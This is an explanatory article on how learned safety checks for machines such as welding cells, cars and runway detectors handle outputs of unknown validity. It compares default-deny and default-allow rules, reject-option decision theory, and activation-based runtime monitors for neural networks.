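# Treating outputs of unknown validity as invalid in learned safety checks for machines

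## Why some outputs fit neither "valid" nor "invalid"

A learned safety check is a trained model that classifies whether a machine may act on an output, such as a robot's planned motion or a camera system's report that an area is clear. The simplest checks sort outputs into two classes: valid (safe to act on) and invalid (not safe to act on). Some outputs will resemble neither the valid nor the invalid cases in the training data, but the machine must still either act on them or not. Under a default-deny rule, the machine acts only on outputs that the check classifies as valid, so it treats any output the check cannot classify as invalid. Under a default-allow rule, the machine acts on every output except those that the check classifies as invalid.

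Fernández-Iglesias, Buitrago and Sahelices (2025), in *Reliable Detection of Unsafe Scenarios in Industrial Lines Using Deep Contrastive Learning*, describe a group of press-welding cells whose only certified protection is fences and safety doors. A closed door keeps people from walking in, but someone or something may already be inside. The researchers therefore mounted a camera above the cell and trained a model on pictures of the cell in normal operation and pictures of the cell with a person in it. They also added a second stage to catch stray objects, but suppose that a factory relies on the two-class model alone. A maintenance worker leaves a 20 cm drill on the floor, walks out and shuts the door. No training picture contained a drill, and at the camera's resolution of about 4 mm per pixel, the drill is only some 50 pixels long in an image 1,920 pixels wide. The model classifies the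 cell as clear, and the press starts.

The machine in this case is the cell, including its robots and press. The output is the report "cell clear", and the learned safety check is the model that judges from the camera image whether the machine may act on that report. If there is a drill on the floor, the report is invalid even if the check accepts it, because validity depends on what is actually in the cell. The fallback, which is what the machine does when the check refuses an output, is to stay stopped. For a cell at rest, this is also a safe state, meaning one the machine can stay in without causing harm.

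The model in the welding cell only returns a verdict. It can interrupt the safety circuit, but the circuit holds the press still. This separation matters most when the verdict is "unknown". If the model abstains, what the press does next is still undecided, and an engineer who wires "no verdict" to "start" has built a default-allow system, perhaps without noticing. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) treats detection and reaction as separate design problems and finds that most research deals with detection alone. The right reaction also depends on the machine. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) suggests that a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to recognise it, but a welding press does not have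 that option.

### A verdict for every input

Every output is in truth either valid or invalid. "Unknown" describes the state of the check's evidence, and an ordinary two-class classifier has no way to express it. The classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of the higher-scoring label is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its lead over the other label's score. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so it doesn't measure whether either label fits. The classifier will label a drill on the floor, a flooded floor and a screen of static as either valid or invalid. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, describes always returning a prediction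 as a drawback of machine learning in general.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common family of networks can produce a large lead on inputs unlike any they were trained on. ReLU networks consist of units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the input (plus a constant). If an input is scaled up, it moves away from the training data along a straight line, and past some point that line stays in a single region. The lead d then grows steadily with distance, and the probability of the winning label approaches 1. The result holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition that trained networks almost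 always meet. A rule that refuses low-confidence verdicts therefore does not catch these inputs.

The theorem does not apply directly to camera images. As Hein and colleagues point out, pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. They also cite many reports of networks confidently classifying nonsense images and unrelated photographs, so the concern remains in practice even where the proof does not apply. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class, in effect "none of these", whose probability dominates far from the data.

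Photographing the drill and retraining would solve the problem only for drills. Fernández-Iglesias and colleagues note that the set of objects that could turn up in a cell is practically unlimited, from cleaning utensils and wires to parts from another production process. More generally, according to the National Academies, the training examples are the specification of a learned component, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. Collecting novel inputs is also almost paradoxical, because whoever collects them will usually want to train on them, and then they are no longer novel.

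The National Academies also describe a less obvious problem, which is that a classifier learns only the features its training task requires. A model that has learned to tell people from machinery may have learned nothing about the floor. If so, a drill on the floor barely changes the model's internal representation of the cell, and the check returns "valid" with its usual confidence.

### Three sources of the unknown

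Some outputs fit neither category because the input is new to the model. The drill is an example, since nothing like it appears in the training data. Ferreira and colleagues give another from driving, where a model assigns each part of a street scene to one of a fixed list of classes. A dog crosses the road, but the list has no class for dogs. Sometimes the parts are familiar and only the arrangement is new, as with an overturned truck.

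Ambiguous inputs are different, since the training data may hold many similar cases, some valid and some invalid. For example, a dark shape half hidden behind the press could be a hose that belongs there or the toe of a boot. More pictures of the same kind may not show which it is, and a bigger network probably would not help, but a second camera angle might. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that the measured features sometimes do not determine the answer, however many examples the model learns from. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. When people disagree about how to label an image, they argue, some error remains for every possible classifier, and only changes in how engineers collect and prepare the data can reduce it.

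Some methods can distinguish a novel input from an ambiguous one, which a probability of 50% cannot do. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) uses one called conformal prediction, which tries each label on the input and keeps the label if enough past examples look at least as strange as the input does with that label. If the method keeps exactly one label, that is the verdict. If it keeps neither, it treats the input as novel, and if it keeps both, as ambiguous.

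The remaining source is missing, stale or corrupted data. Researchers often treat it as a form of novelty. Hendrickx and colleagues, for example, list broken sensors among the reasons an input may differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues describe faulty pixels, shifted pixels and noise from failing hardware. Keeping bad data separate is useful in practice because it needs a different remedy. A backup sensor can make up for a broken camera, but it does not help when a dog appears and the model has no label for dogs.

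Stale data need particular care because they can look normal. If the camera freezes, the check keeps receiving a picture of the empty cell from before the maintenance worker went in. The picture resembles the training data, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem, but checking the picture's time stamp against the clock will.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A safety engineer wants to catch wrong verdicts, which are only loosely related to whether data is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the model trained. A model can judge some out-of-distribution data correctly and misjudge some data that resembles its training data, so "unknown" is not equivalent to out-of-distribution.

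In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and brightened the photographs in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step a photograph becomes out-of-distribution. A monitor that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one at the first step. Familiar photographs did not guarantee correct answers either, since the network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 it was trained on.

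The same researchers then tested what share of the network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those. In 18 trials, the outside images showed classes that the network had no label for. The median share of errors caught was below 93%, so in at least half of these trials more than 7% of the errors got through, all of them on familiar kinds of image. The detector caught a smaller share when the outside images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. The 7% figure is not an estimate for a factory, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the testers include, and small photographs are very different from the conditions in a welding cell. But the result does show that better novelty detection alone will not eliminate missed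 errors.

The match is even looser for a safety check. A photograph sorter cannot correctly label a photograph from a class it has no label for, but a two-class safety check may well label the report correctly, since the drill makes the report invalid and "invalid" is one of the check's two labels.

Guérin and colleagues use the term out-of-model-scope for inputs on which a particular model gives the wrong answer, whether or not the input is familiar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three separate monitors on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One covers the operating conditions that the designers specified, another covers resemblance to the training data, and the third looks for anomalies in the model's internal states and outputs. The third is needed for cases that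 the other two cannot catch. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes an image that looks ordinary and yields a numerically confident output, although the internal features the model normally relies on are absent, and recommends discarding that output.

When a check classifies an output, nobody knows whether the classification is right, so the check has to rely on indirect signs of error. Unfamiliarity is one of the better signs, but it is imperfect. A check that returns "unknown" for all unfamiliar inputs and only those will refuse some outputs it would have classified correctly and pass others it classifies wrongly.

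### What each rule does with the unknown

An output is either valid or invalid, and the check can label it "valid", "invalid" or "unknown", which makes six combinations. A false alarm occurs when the check refuses a valid output, and a missed hazard occurs when it accepts an invalid one.

| Truth | Verdict | Result under default-deny | Result under default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | "valid" | Correct acceptance | Correct acceptance |
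| Valid | "invalid" | False alarm | False alarm |
| Valid | "unknown" | False alarm | Correct acceptance |
| Invalid | "valid" | Missed hazard | Missed hazard |
| Invalid | "invalid" | Correct refusal | Correct refusal |
| Invalid | "unknown" | Correct refusal | Missed hazard |

Default-deny and default-allow differ only in how they treat "unknown" outputs. Suppose a check handles 1,000 requests to start the cell, 990 made when the cell is clear and 10 when something is inside. Of the 990, it returns "unknown" for 30 and wrongly returns "invalid" for another 5. Of the 10 hazards, it returns "unknown" for 6, "invalid" for 3 and "valid" for 1. Its coverage, the share of outputs other than "unknown", is 96.4%. Default-deny produces 35 false alarms and 1 missed hazard, while default-allow produces 5 false alarms and 7 missed hazards. Whether avoiding 6 missed hazards justifies 30 extra stops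 depends on the consequences of a stop and of an accident.

One hazard gets through under both rules because the check classified it as valid with high confidence. Default-deny helps only with hazards in the "unknown" rows. With a plain two-class classifier, those rows are empty, so both rules give the same results and default-deny adds no protection.

### Where the rule comes from

In computer security, default-deny is called "fail-safe defaults". E. Glaser suggested in 1965 that a system should refuse access unless someone has permission, instead of granting it unless a rule forbids it. One reason is that some objects in any large system will get too little thought, and refusal is the safer outcome for those. Another is that mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people, who soon complain, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends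 to let someone in, which can go unnoticed for a long time. False alarms and missed hazards differ in much the same way, because the whole shift notices a needless stop at once, while a missed hazard may leave no trace until somebody gets hurt.

The idea also comes from safety circuits. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Principle, closed circuit* (1968) defines the closed-circuit principle of railway signalling, under which a circuit normally carries current and any interruption puts whatever it controls into its most restrictive condition. *Design of control circuits on closed circuit principle* (1968) requires this design for nearly all control circuits that affect the safety of trains. *Track circuit requirements* applies it to the rails by requiring the relay that controls a signal to lose its current when a rail breaks, so the designer does not need to foresee why the rail might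 break. Factory machinery works the same way. In the welding cell, a break in the signal from any door, light curtain or emergency stop puts the machine into a safe state. *Survey on embodied AI for industry* calls for industrial robots to return to a safe state in a similar way after a malfunction, a sensor irregularity or an unforeseen disruption.

When a wire is cut, the current stops and the circuit goes to its default state without any extra mechanism. A two-class classifier has no equivalent signal. Given an input unlike anything in its training data, it still returns "valid" or "invalid", with no indication that the input is unfamiliar. Engineers who want a learned check to deny by default have to build that indication themselves.

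## Deciding whether an unknown output should stop the machine

When a check returns "unknown", the machine can either act on the output or refuse it. Let p be the chance that the output is invalid, M the cost of acting on an invalid output and S the cost of refusing. If acting on a valid output costs nothing, acting has an expected cost of p × M. Refusing costs S whether or not the output was valid, because the machine stops either way. Refusal is therefore the cheaper choice when pM is greater than S, or in other words when

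p > S/M.

Suppose that a needless stop of the welding cell costs €50 in lost production, and that acting on an invalid output causes an injury costing €5 million. The cell should stop when the chance that an output is invalid exceeds a limit of 50/5,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. Now take a car on a motorway whose only fallback is an emergency stop, and suppose that acting on an invalid output again costs €5 million. If one emergency stop in 100 causes a crash that also costs €5 million, a stop costs €50,000 on average and the limit is 1 in 100. An output with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being invalid should therefore stop the cell but not the car. Acting on it costs €5,000 on average, compared with €50 for stopping the cell and €50,000 for stopping the car.

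M is also an average. The €5 million figure assumes that every invalid "cell clear" report leads to an injury, but a drill on the floor would often hurt nobody. If only one invalid report in 100 led to an injury, M would be €50,000 and the limit for the cell would rise to 1 in 1,000. Some errors do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues mention a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp, which might not change how it drives.

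*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) derives the same kind of limit for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Its general formula allows the treatment to cost more for a healthy patient than for an ill one. For a machine, a justified stop would then cost less than a needless one. If justified stops cost nothing, the limit becomes S/(S + M), which is 1 in 100,001 for the cell, so the simpler formula is good enough when M is much larger than S.

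### Chow's rule

The formula is closely related to a rule from character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned weights to a character-reading machine's errors, rejections and correct readings, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting. Under Chow's rule, a classifier declines to answer when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds the penalty for declining, as a fraction of the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty for declining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, the classifier gives a label only when that label's probability is above 0.8.

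For a safety check, the penalty for declining is S/M. The check would return "valid" when p is below S/M, "invalid" when p is above 1 − S/M, and "unknown" in between. Under default-deny, only the lower limit affects what the machine does. According to the 2020 paper, the classifier doesn't have to estimate the exact probability, only which side of the limit it is on.

Chow's rule assumes that the costs are known and the probabilities are trustworthy. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) notes that the costs are hard to set because they often come in different units. In the cell, someone has to weigh minutes of production against a crushed hand. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) avoids converting between units by reporting the hazard removed, the hazard that remains and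 the work lost separately, although someone must still decide how much lost work is acceptable. A rough estimate is often enough, since only the ratio between the costs matters. If an injury costs between €1 million and €10 million, the limit for the cell lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200,000, and the risk from most unknown outputs will be well above both.

Trustworthy probabilities are harder to get. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the exact knowledge Chow's rule requires is impossible to have in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. A limit of 1 in 100,000 leaves very little room for such errors. Even if a network's stated confidence of 99.99% were accurate, p would be 1 in 10,000, which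 is ten times too high for the press to start.

### Why p is usually missing

An engineer can estimate p for an ambiguous output by counting similar past cases. If the camera sees a dark shape half hidden behind the press, the engineer can check records of similar shapes to see how many were hoses and how many were boots. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100, the engineer needs about 300 similar cases, none of them invalid. For 1 in 100,000, the engineer needs about 300,000. A novel output has no similar cases to count, so Hendrickx and colleagues class Chow's work under ambiguity rather than novelty.

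Franc and colleagues extend Chow's rule to novel inputs. Their classifier rejects an input when

r + D × π/(1 − π) × g

is greater than the cost of rejecting a familiar input. Here r is the expected cost of error if the input is familiar, D is the extra cost of answering on a novel input instead of rejecting it, π is the share of all inputs that are novel, and g is how many times likelier this input is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. With no novel inputs, π is zero and Chow's rule remains. The formula is optimal, but it requires the engineer to know how often novel inputs occur and what they look like. It also moves the problem of p into D, because the cost of acting on a novel output depends on how many novel outputs are invalid.

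*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector of unfamiliar inputs, there is some distribution of unfamiliar inputs on which it does no better than random guessing. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a related impossibility result for cases where the range of possible distributions is wide enough. Detectors may still work on the objects that turn up in factories, but these theorems imply that any figure for p depends on an assumption about what those objects are.

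The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows that the error rate on flagged images depends heavily on the kind of novelty. One of their monitors flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). Their results imply that the runway detector was wrong on about 21% of the ordinary test images that this monitor flagged, barely more than the 20% for all ordinary test images. The figure was 30% in the heaviest simulated fog and 82% with the heaviest random noise. The monitor gave the same verdict each time, so an engineer could not have told from the verdict alone which error rate applied.

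### The worst-case argument

Without a figure for p, an engineer can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. In the cell, acting on an unknown output could cost €5 million and refusing it costs €50, so the press should stay stopped.

A milder rule, minimax regret, compares how much worse each option could turn out than the alternative and picks the one with the smaller maximum. Dominitz and Manski show that when p is known only to lie within a range, this means refusing if the midpoint of the range is above the limit. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the midpoint is 1/2, and both the press and the car should stop. If there is good evidence that p is at most 1 in 1,000, the midpoint is 1 in 2,000, so the press should still stop but the car should keep going.

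Another argument for stopping the machine is that engineers designed the stop and can measure the losses it causes, whereas nobody has listed everything that could happen when the press closes on an object the check has never seen. Dominitz and Manski cite work by Grant and Quiggin on this problem. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will underestimate the losses from an option that is open to surprises, such as letting the press close.

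Dominitz and Manski propose adding a single unlisted possibility to the analysis, giving it a weight, and setting bounds on how much worse acting could be than refusing if it came true. Suppose acting saves €50 in the listed cases, which have a total weight of 1, and costs at least €5,000 more than refusing in the unlisted case. Giving the unlisted case a weight of 1 in 100 is then enough to favour refusal. They admit the weight may be hard to choose.

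### The objection that nothing would ever run

The classic objection comes from Harsanyi (1975), who argues against the philosopher John Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He objects that maximin lets the worst outcome settle a decision no matter how improbable it is. Suppose someone in New York has two job offers, a tedious one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin demands the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

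The objection applies to the welding cell. Even if a picture of an empty cell matches thousands of training pictures, the frame may be frozen or a person may be standing in a blind spot. The worst outcome of any start is an injury, so following maximin would mean rejecting the outputs that the check judges valid as well as the unknown ones, and the cell would never run. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues point out in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that a component that always declines to answer makes no errors but is useless.

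*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a partial version of the problem, in which a robot can keep planning without taking a step because a safety watchdog forbids slightly risky positions, a timer penalises detours, and an energy manager discourages starting from rest. For some machines, even standing still fails the worst-case test. The worst outcome for a car on a motorway is a fatal crash whether it stops or continues, so maximin ranks the two options equally.

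*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) replies to the street example that people don't cross blindfolded, and that what they see when they look first reduces the risk. Similarly, a default-deny check examines the evidence first and lets the machine act if the evidence is good. The paper also distinguishes a risk to one person's life from harm that spreads to everyone, but this reply is less useful here because a press accident is clearly of the first kind.

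The first reply works only if the machine has a bounded operating domain, a defined set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. Dario and colleagues specify clear daylight, a marked runway in full view and a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles for the runway detector. Most outputs within such bounds should look familiar, so unknown ones can stay rare. But Bensalem and colleagues observe that engineers often use learned components precisely because the surroundings are open and changing, and unfamiliar things will turn up constantly in such places.

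The total cost of stopping must also be tolerable. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests to start the cell, the check returned "unknown" 36 times, which costs €1,800 under default-deny. If it returned "unknown" for half of the requests, the cost would be €25,000. The estimate of €50 per stop would probably then be too low, because the cell could no longer catch up on lost production between stops.

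This reply does not answer Harsanyi's further point that where maximin gives sensible advice, it does so because comparing expected costs would give much the same advice. That seems right for the cell. Refusing has the lower expected cost whenever p is above 1 in 100,000, and nobody could have enough evidence to show that p is below that limit for a completely new kind of output. The case for stopping the press therefore doesn't depend on assuming the worst. On the motorway, a few hundred recorded encounters with an object such as a drifting plastic bag might show that p is below 1 in 100 for that kind of object, and then an emergency stop would be the wrong choice.

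### Alternatives to stopping and carrying on

A machine may also be able to ask a human, slow down or consult a second sensor. The table compares the expected cost of each policy for one unknown output with a 1 in 100 chance of being invalid. The figures for these three options are invented for illustration. Having a person look at the camera picture costs €10, and the person misses one hazard in 100. Driving at half speed adds €500 to the expected cost because of the risk from traffic behind, and it cuts the harm of a collision to a quarter, in proportion to the car's kinetic energy. The second sensor misses one hazard in 100 and wrongly rejects one valid output in 20, and the machine stops whenever the sensor rejects an output.

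| Policy | Welding cell | Car on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny | €50 | €50,000 |
| Default-allow | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Ask a human | about €510 | too slow |
| Reduced speed | no use for a press | €13,000 |
| Second independent sensor | about €500 | about €3,500 |

Default-deny is the better policy in the cell because a stop causes so little loss. Even a policy that catches 99% of hazards leads to ten times the loss. Railways are similar. According to Zoppi and colleagues, traditional railway systems already treat a component that stays silent for many cycles as faulty, so repeated abstentions would lead to a safe state. They add that stopping is not an option in aerospace, where the system has to handle a missing answer another way. Ferreira and colleagues say that emergency braking on a highway may itself be unsafe.

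Default-allow is the cheapest policy only when p is much lower. If the chance of an invalid output on the motorway is 1 in 1,000, slowing down is cheapest, at €1,750. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, carrying on is cheapest, at €500.

A human can help only if they answer before the machine has to start its fallback. At 120 km/h, a car travels 33 m per second and needs about 79 m to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²). If it cannot identify something 100 m ahead, it must start braking within 21 m, or about 0.6 seconds. Even an attentive driver takes around a second to react, and someone who hasn't been watching the road will need longer. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control back to a driver can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction.

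The cell has no such deadline, because the press can wait in its safe state for as long as the person needs. The accuracy of the person's answer matters more. With the figures above, having someone check the camera picture is better than a €50 stop only if they miss fewer than about one hazard in 1,250. A worker who walks in and inspects the floor might be that accurate, but the cell has to stay stopped during the inspection, so this amounts to default-deny with a human to release the machine.

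Reducing speed works when it makes an accident less severe or gives the system time to gather more information. If the car brakes to 60 km/h as soon as it detects the unidentified object, it has about 3.6 seconds to identify the object before it must start braking to a full stop, compared with 0.6 seconds at full speed. Slowing a press doesn't make an accident less severe, because the press still crushes whatever is inside.

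A second sensor is the cheapest policy for the car in the table, but only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Another camera whose model trained on the same pictures would probably miss the drill for the same reason. A laser scanner could detect an object on the floor without recognising it. Ferreira and colleagues find that such cross-checks work mainly for tasks with a geometric component and do little for purely semantic ones. Radar may confirm that an object is on the road but cannot show whether it is a cardboard box or a block of concrete. Other data can sometimes help identify an object. In an example from Zoppi and colleagues, a car checks an uncertain road sign against its GPS position.

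### Questions for a given machine

- Does the machine have a safe state that it can reach from wherever it is? If not, stopping may be as dangerous as carrying on, and S must include the accidents that stops cause.
- What is S/M, using the average harm from an invalid output and not the worst imaginable harm?
- Is there evidence from comparable cases that p is below S/M? If there is, the machine can carry on. If there isn't and a stop is cheap, it should refuse.
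- How much time is left before the fallback must begin, and can a person give a reliable answer within it?
- Would moving more slowly reduce the harm, or only delay it?
- Could a sensor that works on a different principle settle the question?
- How often will unknown outputs occur in the intended operating domain, and can the owner afford that many refusals?

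## Building a check that can say "unknown"

An engineer who wants a check that can return "unknown" must decide whether it compares each output with known invalid cases, known valid cases, or both.

### Three designs

Suppose the check in the welding cell learns only the invalid cases. It could be a person detector that lets the press start whenever it finds nobody. This design is default-allow, so the press starts when the object is a drill, because a drill isn't a person.

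The opposite, default-deny design learns the valid cases and refuses everything else. The model learns how the empty cell looks in different light and with the robots in different positions, and the press can start only when a new picture falls within that range. A picture of the cell with a drill in it falls outside the range, even if nobody thought of drills, as long as the drill changes something the model measures.

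A check can also learn both groups and compare each output with each of them.

| The output resembles | Check learns invalid cases | Check learns valid cases | Check learns both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid cases only | Act | Act | Act |
| Invalid cases only | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both | Refuse | Act | Undecided |
| Neither | Act | Refuse | Undecided |

A check that learns both groups has no built-in default. It becomes default-deny only if an engineer makes the machine refuse in the bottom two rows. Conformal prediction can keep both labels or neither, and an engineer still has to decide whether the machine refuses in those cases.

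The table also shows a weakness of learning only the valid cases. A picture with a dark shape behind the press that could be a hose or a boot resembles many pictures of a clear cell, so the check accepts it. A check that had also learned pictures of boots could detect that the picture resembles both, but it would need pictures of hazards, which are scarcer than pictures of normal operation.

With default-deny, designers still have to choose how large to make the valid region. A loose boundary lets unknown outputs in, and a tight one causes false alarms.

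### On/off patterns inside the network

A shadow can change more pixels than a drill does, so comparing raw pictures is a poor way to tell whether a cell is clear. The later layers of a network are more useful, because their units tend to respond to high-level features. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, compare which of these units are on, meaning that their value is above zero. The method has five steps:

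1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, write down a 1 for every unit in a chosen layer that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A layer of 40 units gives a string of 40 digits.
3. Store the strings separately for each class.
4. Add every string that differs from a stored one in at most a chosen number of positions. The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance. If the stored string is 001 and the tolerance is 1, this step adds 101, 011 and 000.
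5. In operation, look up the new input's string in the set for the class that the network has chosen, and raise a warning if it isn't there.

A safety check only needs the set for "valid", since a verdict of "invalid" stops the machine anyway.

With 40 units, raising the tolerance from 1 to 2 increases the number of strings that a single stored string covers from 41 to 821. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The last column below follows from their figures.

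| Tolerance | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Cheng and colleagues point out that at a tolerance of 2 the monitor gives no warning 99.4% of the time, and that its rare warnings deserve attention. That tolerance may suit a monitor that advises a driver, but it misses 84% of the errors. A tolerance of 0 is much better for the welding press, where a missed hazard is far worse than a stop.

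They also monitored the "stop sign" verdicts of a traffic-sign network. At a tolerance of 3, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.5% of those. These percentages are consistent with 6 errors among 11 flagged images in a sample of only 240. Both experiments used familiar kinds of image, so they tested how well the monitor finds ordinary mistakes, not novel objects.

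The method needs the training images and access to the network's internals, and the monitored units must be ReLUs. It stores the strings in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram, so lookup time is proportional to the number of units. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units. For larger layers, the method monitors only the units that most influence the verdict, such as 21 of the 84 units in the traffic-sign network.

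The monitor misses any unknown input that switches on the same units as a familiar one. If the network never learned to represent the floor, a drill on the floor may not change which units switch on.

### Boxes around the activations

An on/off pattern also leaves out how strongly each unit responds. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) keep this information by recording the lowest and highest value of each unit over the correctly classified training images of a class. Together, these ranges form a box, which is a rectangle when there are two units.

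In their small example, four training inputs of one class produce the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first unit and 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts values of (0.45, 0.50) and rejects values of (0.45, 0.90). An on/off monitor could not distinguish these two inputs, because both units are on for both.

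One box per class can contain a lot of empty space, so the researchers first group nearby training values and then draw a box around each group.

Boxes take little computation, since the monitor only compares each value with two limits per box. On the digits, monitoring four layers took about 2 seconds for 10,000 images, while the on/off method took 17 seconds for a single layer. The on/off method ran out of memory when it had to cover all 84 units of one layer. More complicated shapes did not help much. Octagons around the values in one layer took 121 seconds, and they caught fewer novel inputs and raised more false alarms than boxes in four layers.

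Henzinger and colleagues tested for novelty directly by training networks on some classes in a dataset and then showing them all of the classes. Rejecting answers with confidence below 90% or 99% worked poorly when the network knew only a few classes, because it tended to give novel images the same extreme probabilities as familiar ones.

The boxes never reject an input used to build them, but a valid input just outside them causes a false alarm. When the researchers also used the familiar test images to build the boxes, the false alarms necessarily disappeared, and the monitor still caught nearly as many novel images. Small datasets are a problem, so for the traffic-sign data, which had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the researchers used coarser groups and enlarged every box by 10%.

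The check accepts any unknown input whose values fall inside a box for the chosen class. Boxes also check each unit separately, so they can miss an unusual combination of individually normal values. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a different kind of novelty detector alongside them.

### Boxes for right and wrong verdicts

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, add a second set of boxes, drawn around the training inputs that the network got wrong. For the welding cell, one set would come from pictures that the check rightly labelled "clear", and the other from pictures that it wrongly labelled "clear". The monitor then gives these verdicts:

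- inside a "correct" box only: accept
- inside an "incorrect" box only: reject
- inside both kinds of box: uncertainty
- inside neither: reject

Their worked example has a network with two monitored units and six training inputs that it assigns to class 1. It is right about four of them, with values of (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It is wrong about the other two, with values of (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). The four correct points form two groups, so the monitor has three boxes:

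- correct: 0.078 to 0.222 by 0.062 to 0.162
- correct: 0.69 to 0.79 by 0.61 to 0.71
- incorrect: 0.289 to 0.389 by 0.281 to 0.381

None of these boxes overlap, so the monitor can never return "uncertainty". If one large box instead covers all four correct points, it spans 0.078 to 0.79 in one dimension and 0.062 to 0.71 in the other. This box contains the whole "incorrect" box, so the monitor can return "uncertainty". The table shows the results of applying the rules to three new points under each arrangement.

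| New point | Two small "correct" boxes | One large "correct" box |
|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | Accept | Accept |
| (0.30, 0.30) | Reject (incorrect only) | Uncertainty (both) |
| (0.58, 0.56) | Reject (neither) | Accept |

The last point is the dangerous one. It lies in the gap between the two groups of correct points, and the monitor accepts it only because the large box spans that gap. Smaller boxes solve this, but if each one shrinks to hold a single training point, the monitor will reject almost everything new.

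Wu and colleagues treat frequent "uncertainty" verdicts as a sign that the boxes are too coarse or that the network cannot separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. They leave the machine's reaction to these verdicts for later research. Their monitor rejects points that match neither set, so it is already default-deny for novel inputs. To make it default-deny for ambiguous inputs as well, an engineer has to treat "uncertainty" as a refusal. Logging "neither" separately from "incorrect only" would also help, because the two need different repairs.

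To test the monitors, the researchers mixed 10,000 handwritten digits with 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors rejected very few digits that the network had read correctly, but in most settings they also let many abnormal inputs through. Smaller boxes caught more of these. The best layer to monitor was the last one for a network trained on digits and often the fourth from last for one trained on clothing. The researchers found no rule for predicting the best layer.

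The method adds little run-time overhead compared with a single set of boxes, but it needs examples of the network's own mistakes. The digit network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training images correctly, which leaves about 144 mistakes, or roughly 14 per class. A good safety check may provide even fewer examples of missed hazards.

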